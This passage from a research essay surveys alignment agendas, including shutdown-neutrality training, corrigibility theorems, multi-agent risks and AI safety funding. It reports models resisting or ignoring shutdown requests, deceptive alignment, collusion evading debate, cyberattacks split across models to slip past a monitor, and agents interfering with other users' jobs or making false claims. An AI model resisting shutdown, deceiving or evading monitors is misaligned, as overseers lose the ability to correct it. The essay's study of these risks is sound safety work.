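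Deceptive alignment could defeat the method, since a model that wanted to keep running could choose run lengths at random during training and resist shutdown later. Thornley proposes starting DReST at the beginning of reinforcement learning, when the system is unlikely to be deceptive, so that it never learns to prefer longer runs. But pretraining comes earlier and may already have given the model the drive for self-preservation that Bengio's group worries about. The experiments did not test an early start, because they used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

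An agent might also lose the property after training. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies with theorems showing that such agents can avoid strategies that are plainly worse than an alternative, so they are under no pressure to change. Thornley accepts that the question is open, because an agent has a reason to protect its preferences but no obvious reason to protect the gaps in them.

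Some failures would remain even if POST held perfectly. The argument rules out an agent sacrificing something to avoid shutdown, but not avoiding it without a sacrifice or as a side effect. For example, an agent might move to a faster computer to do better work, and the old shutdown button would no longer shut it down. Thornley also expects that developers would have to train agents separately to repair the button and to build only corrigible successors.

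Researchers mostly have to check the result by watching what agents do. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave seven current models a way to verify the sender. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on where the recordings came from. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one benchmark, and some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Without the verification system, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on that benchmark rose from zero to 23%. In the same setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files.

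These tests are useful for comparing models, but they measure only whether a model stops when told to. A model could stop every time and still prefer to keep running, and might therefore try to prevent the request. It might also recognize the test. Outside judges had more trouble identifying tests that used recordings of real developers' conversations than tests that used benchmark tasks, so using such recordings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Thornley's behavioral definition of preference doesn't help either, because it covers every choice the agent would make, including choices after release that no tester has seen.

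### Routes that need less from training

Impossibility results can be useful before anyone trains anything. If a system computes the utility indifference formula, its designers can conclude without an experiment that it won't make sure the systems it builds can be switched off. Researchers can also use such results to find which assumption to drop, as Thornley did with completeness. But the results rule out only designs that meet their assumptions, and it is often unclear whether a trained network does.

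Theorems about what a safe agent needs are further from practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyzes the shutdown problem as a game in which the AI's objective is to satisfy human preferences. Developers would still have to instill that objective.

A new architecture could have the required property by construction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proves, within a mathematical model, that it makes them corrigible. Developers could use it in agents with explicit utility functions, which today's language models don't have. Infra-Bayesianism could eventually lead to an architecture too, though it is still mostly a theory.

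Theory can also guide the choice among existing training algorithms. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some of them, including Q-learning, do not reward agents for avoiding interruptions. In a later grid experiment, as Thornley and colleagues recount, an agent trained with a related algorithm allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. The theory correctly predicted this difference. However, the result doesn't extend to policy gradient methods, which include A2C and PPO and which developers commonly use for RLHF. An agent that was never rewarded for resisting shutdown could also start to resist it in a new situation.

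Better concepts could make interpretability less dependent on labels that come from texts and behavior. If the work on natural abstractions succeeds, researchers could look for structures with specified mathematical properties instead. They would still need evidence that a given structure represents a concept such as deception. This route also depends on future systems forming concepts similar to ours. If those systems do not, it would fail along with mainstream methods.

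The last route is to argue against building such systems. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that failure to produce corrigible agents "seems like sufficient reason to give up on a project". MIRI, where several of them worked, has since followed that reasoning. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coauthored the 2015 paper, published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

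This argument doesn't depend on any training method working, and it becomes stronger as other agendas fail. But it does depend on governments acting, and researchers' failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Thorstad also denies that the shutdown theorems establish a risk of catastrophe, since they reveal little about how an agent would respond to an emphatic warning.

If mainstream training failed, the reason for the failure would determine which of these results remained useful. If it failed because people could no longer judge the quality of an AI's work, DReST could still train neutrality, because measuring the length of a run doesn't require that judgment. If it failed because networks learn something other than what training rewards, that would undermine DReST too, although networks might learn a rule as simple as POST even if they had failed to learn human values.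 The impossibility theorems would be true in either case, but they would not provide a safe system to use instead. Infra-Bayesianism and Holtman's layer could provide one only if someone turned them into systems capable enough to compete with neural networks.

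## The common focus on one misaligned model

The alternative agendas mostly examine one AI system at a time, so all of them could succeed and still miss harm that arises when many systems interact. For example, Thornley's method trains an agent to be neutral about its own shutdown, but it doesn't address whether that agent would help another agent stay switched on. Mainstream safety techniques share this limit, and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls them "pointwise" because they govern how one copy of a model responds to one input.

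### What each agenda examines

| Agenda | Unit of analysis | What success would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One network's activations and weights | This model has no hidden goal | Whether honest models could neglect a danger together |
| Formal verification | One AI system or one of its outputs | Its effects are acceptable if the world behaves as modeled | Whether other AI systems behave as modeled |
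| Agent foundations | Usually one idealized agent, sometimes with a human overseer | An agent with certain properties would accept correction | Whether several such agents would work well together |
| Scientist AI | One predictor behind its guardrail | This predictor is very unlikely to be dangerous | Whether the combined effect of several predictors is safe |

Of the four, formal verification is the least restricted to a single model. A proof that a firewall blocks every unauthorized message holds for any number of attackers, and a world model can include other AI systems. But problems arise when developers verify systems separately. Suppose two AI systems each request 60 megawatts from a power line that can carry 100. Each system's gatekeeper assumes that all other users together will draw at most 40, proves that the request is safe, and approves it. The line then overloads. Both proofs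 are valid, but each relies on an assumption that the other system makes false. Verifying the systems together would catch the problem, but someone would need authority over both to require it.

Agent foundations has tools for studying groups, since it borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. Kosoy also aims to define what it means for two agents to be aligned, although the two in question are a person and an AI. Even agents that want the same thing can fail together, just as two drivers who both want to avoid a crash may swerve into each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites theoretical work showing that capable, aligned agents with almost identical objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes.

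Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single predictor, and leave to future work whether it still holds when several predictors interact. Suppose the designers let each predictor raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1, and the risk of harm is 1% without any predictors. One acceptable predictor could raise the risk to 1.1%. If the effects on the log-odds added up, ten could raise it to 2.7% and a hundred to over 99%. The effects might instead overlap or cancel out, but the theorem doesn't cover how they combine.

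### How much research is about single systems

Hammond and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of AI safety research has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single person in mind. They give examples but no count. Other researchers' counts depend heavily on the counting method.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fit it best. Of these, 19 papers fell under interpretability and none under multi-agent safety. They say their other categories, which cover guaranteed safe AI and agent foundations, are framed mainly around individual systems. But they found papers partly by searching titles for safety terms, and they acknowledge that the count of zero understates the companies'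 work on multi-agent safety. For example, their search missed Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation among agents.

Arb Research's 2025 survey found more multi-agent work. Of the about 770 papers and posts it links to outside its section on the big AI companies, 62 (8%) are in the section *Multi-agent first*. Only 24 of those are about aligning multiple AI systems. Others cover topics such as whose values an AI should follow. The survey's interpretability section has about 200 links. These counts come from a hand-picked list and leave out relevant work filed in other sections, such as research on debate between two AI systems. One reader also reported made-up titles in an entry, though it has only three links.

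In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) started with 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and used a language model to help select 163 that engaged with the other field or combined the concerns of both. A second model sorted the contents of those papers into 15 themes. The rarest theme, with six papers, was that showing individual systems are safe does not show that a group of them is safe. This is weak evidence about safety research in general, because the 163 papers are an unusual selection.

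There is plenty of research on groups of models. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of systems made up of several language models, covers 197 works. But the subject is a small part of alignment research, and the four alternatives contribute little to it.

### Harm without a rebellious system

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, perhaps because the people they serve disagree. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or check each other. An agent can take part in miscoordination or conflict while doing exactly what its user wants.

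Copies of one model tend to draw the same conclusion from the same information, so their mistakes do not average out as those of a varied crowd might. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) illustrate this with a traffic experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

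Collusion can defeat methods such as debate, as Dung and Mai's chart indicates, and it can also harm outsiders. Delaney and colleagues mention signs that fairly simple pricing algorithms have colluded over fuel prices. A related danger is that someone could split a cyberattack into steps that look harmless and give each step to a different model. A monitor that watched only one model might miss the attack.

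The broadest version of the concern is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, government and other systems that shape their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could lead from there to an existential catastrophe, without a sudden leap in AI abilities or any openly hostile AI. For example, companies might replace workers with cheaper AI systems, and a government that no longer depended on those workers' taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Each AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked. Success in aligning single models might even speed the process up, because people have more reason to hand decisions to AI systems they can trust.

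This argument is about the future of whole societies, so nobody can test it the way researchers test a model. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. That assumption could be wrong, because badly decayed institutions might no longer be able to support the chip factories and data centers that progress requires.

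### Teams with a common goal

Researchers can run experiments on small groups of AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethical ones.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least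 $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

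The order changed in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles. Half of the test articles were misinformation, and the false ones tended to be more popular. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, with its teams' recommendations containing 3 points more misinformation than its single agents' did, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behavior from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

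Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Single agents' average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. This analysis is weakened by the fact that the transcript-reading model had access to each run's outcome, and that runs in which an agent tries to fix a problem are naturally more likely to end well. The link was also much less clear in the news task.

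The attempts to close the gap are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how responsibility was shared and measured the result. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, the sepsis score rose by 26 points on average. When the manager wrote a safety document for everyone, the score rose by 15 points, apparently because the coders made more cautious choices. Doing both raised it by 32 points. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

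The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Opus 4.1's teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents on this task.

The coders in the sepsis task did not need a hidden goal to produce a dangerous program. A deception detector would probably have found nothing in a coder that finished its own part and never ran the whole program. Developers also have good reasons to train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent that goes beyond them can do harm.

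### One agent per user

Agents that serve different people have no manager to appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs, one agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives results for two of the models.

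| Shared resource | Measure | Claude Opus 5: coordinator, then team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator, then team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Machines that check code before a release | Value of code changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |

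In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing in larger groups. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually finished more valuable work, so measuring only group success would have made the aggressive agents look better.

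The personal assistants often acted before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request but had it in view only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the final order until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5's teams honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, Opus 5's teams did worse when they could message each other than when they could only share patient notes and a calendar. Clearer instructions raised their success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's.

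Many of these failures look like bad organization, and the study measures performance more than alignment. The coordinator also had an advantage because it received every user's request directly. But some of the misconduct was visible at the level of a single model. According to an AI judge, an agent made an unfounded claim about someone in more than half of the Claude teams' runs with personal assistants, though the researchers did not check the judge against human judgments. An interpretability tool that detects false statements could help here, although Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that the false claims caused the poor results.

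Groups of agents have also done harm outside such experiments. For example, OpenAI agents that communicated with each other attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the evaluator METR investigated the attack in August 2026.

### Whether the single model comes first

There is a good case for working on single models first. Hammond and colleagues, who want much more research on groups, concede that aligning even one advanced AI system is far from solved and that groups are harder. Remedies for groups also depend on how well aligned the members are. A safety lead that secretly wanted the project to fail would be worse than no lead, and requiring agents to read their messages does not help if the messages are lies. Srinivasan and colleagues also relied on single-model alignment to define success, since their target was the behavior of a well-aligned single agent.

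That makes single-model alignment necessary, but it isn't a reason to delay research on groups. Companies already deploy teams of agents, and the measures that worked in these experiments required no breakthrough in alignment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be used and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, since some failures take time to develop. Agents might recognize that they are in a behavioral test, so interpretability tools that detect this awareness would be useful for groups too.

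Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that the safety of interacting agents depends on how they are connected and not on the models' weights. The sepsis results contradict the claim about weights, because the gap ranged from 1 point to 59 across the five models even though the teams had the same structure. Both the model and the structure matter, so research on one can't replace research on the other.

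The focus on single models is therefore mostly a sensible division of work. Unlike good generalization, it is not a premise that the agendas share, because a correct reading of a model's goals would still be correct if the main danger came from groups. But all four alternatives would leave the danger from groups in place. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe, of which 3 percentage points come from groups of systems with no bad goals. Complete success with single models would leave those 3 percentage points, and another agenda of the same type would not reduce them. Developers overlook this danger when they treat evidence about one model as evidence that a whole deployment is safe.

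Dividing the work also requires someone to study groups of AI systems. Cooperative AI research, which studies how AI systems and people can work together to mutual benefit, has its own foundation, whose board has included senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have weak incentives to study groups, because it is hard to tell whose product is to blame when several systems cause harm together. They thought progress might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. Since then, researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship program have taken part in all three of the 2026 studies of agent teams described here. This work is now being done, but much of the experimental evidence comes from people connected to one company.

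## Shared funders and grant reviewers

Several of the four alternative agendas depend on the same few grantmakers. If a donor loses a fortune, several agendas may lose their grants in the same year. A subtler risk is that the grantmakers share a mistaken belief that some kind of research is hopeless. That research may then not get done, leaving developers with nothing to fall back on if the funded agendas fail.

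### Who pays for the research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of grantmakers, estimates how much each gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table shows its figures in millions of dollars and each funder's share of the total.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
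| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 1% | 3 | under 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 3% | 40 | 2% |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The bulletin has only one annual figure each for the Long-Term Future Fund and one of the smaller funders, so those figures are counted in both years. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone and is on track for over $1 billion for the year. Using its own figure for 2025 would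 lower its share only to about 70%.

The table covers AI safety in general, including policy work, so it does not show who funds alignment research in particular. It also leaves out government funding, such as the £27 million awarded by the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the £59 million budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. The biggest omission is probably the AI companies' own research budgets, for which there are no comparable public figures. Coefficient Giving's share of all spending must therefore be well below 72%, but researchers who want a grant from a private foundation still depend heavily on it.

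### Money tied to AI companies

Philanthropic funding looks less concentrated in 2026 than in 2025, but much of the new money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on both OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares, and that independent scrutiny of AI companies therefore increasingly depends on their market value.

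Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft thought this was not very unlikely and reported a 10% estimate from Claude. Chen suspects that the established donors are heavily exposed to AI too, including Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

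Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in such a world. That is plausible if share prices fall because AI progress has stalled. But they could also fall because cheaper competitors have taken the market, in which case the agendas would lose funding while AI was still advancing.

### From the call for proposals to the renewal

Grantmakers influence research before anyone applies. In 2025, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, it offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* explains that staff drew up the list with technical advisors and that it was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The organization marked eight areas as ones it was especially eager to fund, and three as ones it encouraged applicants to avoid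 if they had a choice.

Interpretability was well represented, with seven of the 21 areas about making models more transparent. Guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and agent foundations had no areas of their own. Researchers in those fields might have had to apply under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" or "conceptual clarity", both marked with daggers. Most of the other areas started from a language model trained in the usual way, so grantees with quite different methods would still share that premise.

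Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the same call that perhaps no existing approach would work for superintelligent systems. A high bar for moonshots can still be reasonable, because most will fail and they are hard to judge in advance. The call was also only part of its grantmaking. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it has since supported LawZero and approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization that will do what it calls rigorous alignment research.

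The next step is choosing the reviewers, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's unusually detailed published results show how much this choice can matter. For its 2025 round, twelve "recommenders" worked in three panels. The six on the main panel included Nate Soares, who was first author on the corrigibility paper. The three on the fairness panel included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose study of AI safety and AI ethics was discussed earlier. The table gives some of the amounts, in thousands of dollars, from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The "average" column shows the amounts from an extra, simulated recommender that gives all twelve equal influence.

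| Recipient | Main panel | Freedom panel | Fairness panel | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| PIBBSS, which supports interdisciplinary research | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR.AI, a safety research group | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 258 |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 | 140 |

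With only the main panel, PIBBSS would have received $12,000. But the disagreement is smaller than the amounts suggest, because recommenders state how much good each additional dollar would do, and a dollar does less good for an organization that already has money from another panel. A recommendation of zero can therefore mean that the recommender saw no need to add money.

Many funders rank proposals by the average or consensus of their reviewers' opinions, which favors projects that nobody dislikes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about. It recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned that decision.

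Funders judge their grantees again at renewal. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, and recently renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four. Generous renewals let organizations hire and plan, but also make the funder harder to replace if it changes its mind. The terms of renewal can affect what researchers attempt. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute's biologists produced influential papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new topics.

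Finally, researchers may never propose work they expect funders to reject. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". In a reply, a commenter called Buck was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its ambitious agenda, but thought that reverse-engineering networks had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Ambition alone is therefore not a reason to fund an agenda. It is hard to tell how common this self-censorship is, because unwritten applications leave no record.

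### How much extra reviewers add

Suppose a reviewer's score is a project's true value plus an error. Part of the error is noise, such as a misread paragraph, and differs from one reviewer to the next. The rest is a bias that the reviewers share, perhaps because they learned about the field from the same people. Let V be the variance of one reviewer's error and r the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. If k reviewers average their scores, the variance of the remaining error is

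r × V + (1 − r) × V / k

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term, the noise, but not the first, the shared bias. An average of n independent reviewers would have an error variance of V / n. Setting the two equal shows that k reviewers are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten reviewers count as 5.3 if r is 0.1 and as only 1.8 if r is 0.5. With r at 0.5, even a thousand reviewers would be worth slightly less than two independent ones.

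Coefficient Giving has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It says it is moving quickly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because organizations need time to prepare for a possible wave of new donations. If colleagues' errors correlate at 0.5, two colleagues are equivalent to 1.3 independent reviewers and four are equivalent to 1.6, so dropping two approvals loses little. This partly supports the simpler process, but adding one truly independent outsider to the first two colleagues could raise the figure to 2.3. Alignment funders do not seem to have measured this correlation, so these numbers are only illustrations.

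### What studies of grant review found

In *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon tested grant review in other sciences by having new reviewers score 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, which had already funded half and rejected half. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by tossing a coin.

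Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers evaluate 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. However, all 25 had won funding, immediately or after revision, so they may have differed little in quality. Reviewers would probably agree more about a mixture of strong and weak proposals.

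Reviewers can disagree and still be right more often than chance. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed data of this kind for only the grants scored in the top fifth, and found that scores within that range predicted productivity poorly. Reviewers may therefore be useful for rejecting weak proposals but not for ranking good ones.

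The low agreement among reviewers suggests that they do not share a bias. Their scores would correlate if they reflected either real quality or a shared bias, so strong agreement would be ambiguous. Because the scores hardly correlate, neither can explain much of the variation. Most of it must be noise, which adding reviewers would reduce.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found more direct evidence of shared bias in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned medical research proposals to 142 evaluators, who tended to give lower scores to very novel proposals. If alignment reviewers do the same, they will undervalue agendas that rely on unusual assumptions, which are the ones Krakovna wanted in the portfolio. The evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so familiarity does not always help an applicant, although it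 helped topics get onto Open Philanthropy's list.

These results may not transfer well to alignment. Medical reviewers usually judge written proposals in established fields, while alignment grantmakers often talk to applicants and help shape their plans. Medical funders can also compare reviewers' scores with later citations or patents. Alignment funders can count citations too, but they can't yet test whether a project would make a superintelligent system safe, so a shared bias could go unnoticed for much longer.

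### LawZero's overlapping funders

ARIA runs the Safeguarded AI program and also supports Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues thank it in their 2026 paper, along with Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Futures, the Gates Foundation and several Canadian institutions. Readers can't tell from the acknowledgments how much each one gave or what it paid for.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists LawZero's Scientist AI among the Alignment Project's grants, and ARIA is one of that project's backers. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute describes a separate assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board, so his advisory role doesn't show that he influenced LawZero's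 grant.

The overlap makes LawZero financially safer, because it could lose one backer and keep the others. The backers' agreement is good evidence that the plan is worth trying if each examined it separately, but several grants may reflect little more than one opinion if they relied on Bengio's reputation or on one another. ARIA's support for both agendas may also come from a single belief, because Dalrymple, who first directed its program, had counted an early form of Scientist AI as part of guaranteed safe AI. If that belief is wrong, ARIA has made the same mistake twice, though both agendas would fail because of the assumptions they share, not because of ARIA's funding.

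### Attempts to widen the judgment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on many recommenders but one donor, Jaan Tallinn. According to its description of the round, the fund changes its recommenders every round, requires past recipients to apply again, and in 2026 added separate rounds for topics it had rarely funded. A project can be funded because one recommender is excited about it, but this helps unusual projects only if the recommenders have different blind spots. Suppose each of twelve recommenders has an 80% chance of overlooking a good but unusual project. If their judgments are independent, all twelve overlook it only 7% of the time. If there is also a 30% chance that a shared bias makes them all overlook it, the figure rises to 35%. Tallinn also decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts, so his judgment still affects every grant.

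The Alignment Project has the reverse arrangement, with many donors and one review process. Its backers include governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The open call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 winners include economists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, so it clearly reached people outside the usual network. But the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted only 101 proposals for in-depth expert review, so about 95% of the rejections came at the first stage. A bias at that stage would have affected how every backer's money was spent. The institute initially promised another round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely this year.

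Some funders want their grantees to have other donors. More than a quarter of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. FAR.AI, for example, needed about $2.9 million from others to collect its full pledge of $719,000. It had plenty of other backers, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main ones. Matching makes an organization less dependent on one donor but ties each funder's decision to the others', so a project that only one funder believes in may get less.

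Manifund, a small online grantmaker, gives individuals called regrantors a budget and lets each decide alone what to fund. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know about projects the professional has never heard of. Regrantors can also act quickly, and adding more of them is easier than expanding a foundation's staff.

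Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that, as an investment, its $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting altogether. This shows that regrantors can find organizations that a large funder later wants to support. But Manifund chose its examples with hindsight, and it measures success by grants from the field's dominant funder, so a regrantor who backed a valuable project that Coefficient Giving wrongly rejected would look like a failure. Manifund also says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, so their views may be less varied than expected for a group that size.

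A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, lets several funders draw on several evaluators without committing money in advance, though its early money comes partly from Tallinn and Moskovitz. It has decided its first round of grants, but it is too soon to judge the results. None of these funders has published a controlled test of its method. A funder could run one by repeating Cole, Cole and Simon's experiment using alignment proposals. It would send the same proposals to two panels with different backgrounds, record how often they disagreed, and fund some of the projects that only one panel liked. A few years later, researchers who did not know the panels' scores could assess what those projects had produced.

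## Shared training routes, forums and prior beliefs

Researchers can share a mistaken belief without sharing a funder, an employer or an agenda. Suppose three researchers read an influential essay that exaggerates how strongly AI systems will resist being shut down. One designs agents that accept shutdown, another searches neural networks for signs of self-preservation, and the third builds a predictor with no goals to protect. Their methods have little in common, but if the main danger lies elsewhere, all three have spent years working on the wrong problem.

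### Where researchers pick up their beliefs

Alignment research grew largely out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers say those writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects several of the field's technical problems to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, it links research on harmful side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips.

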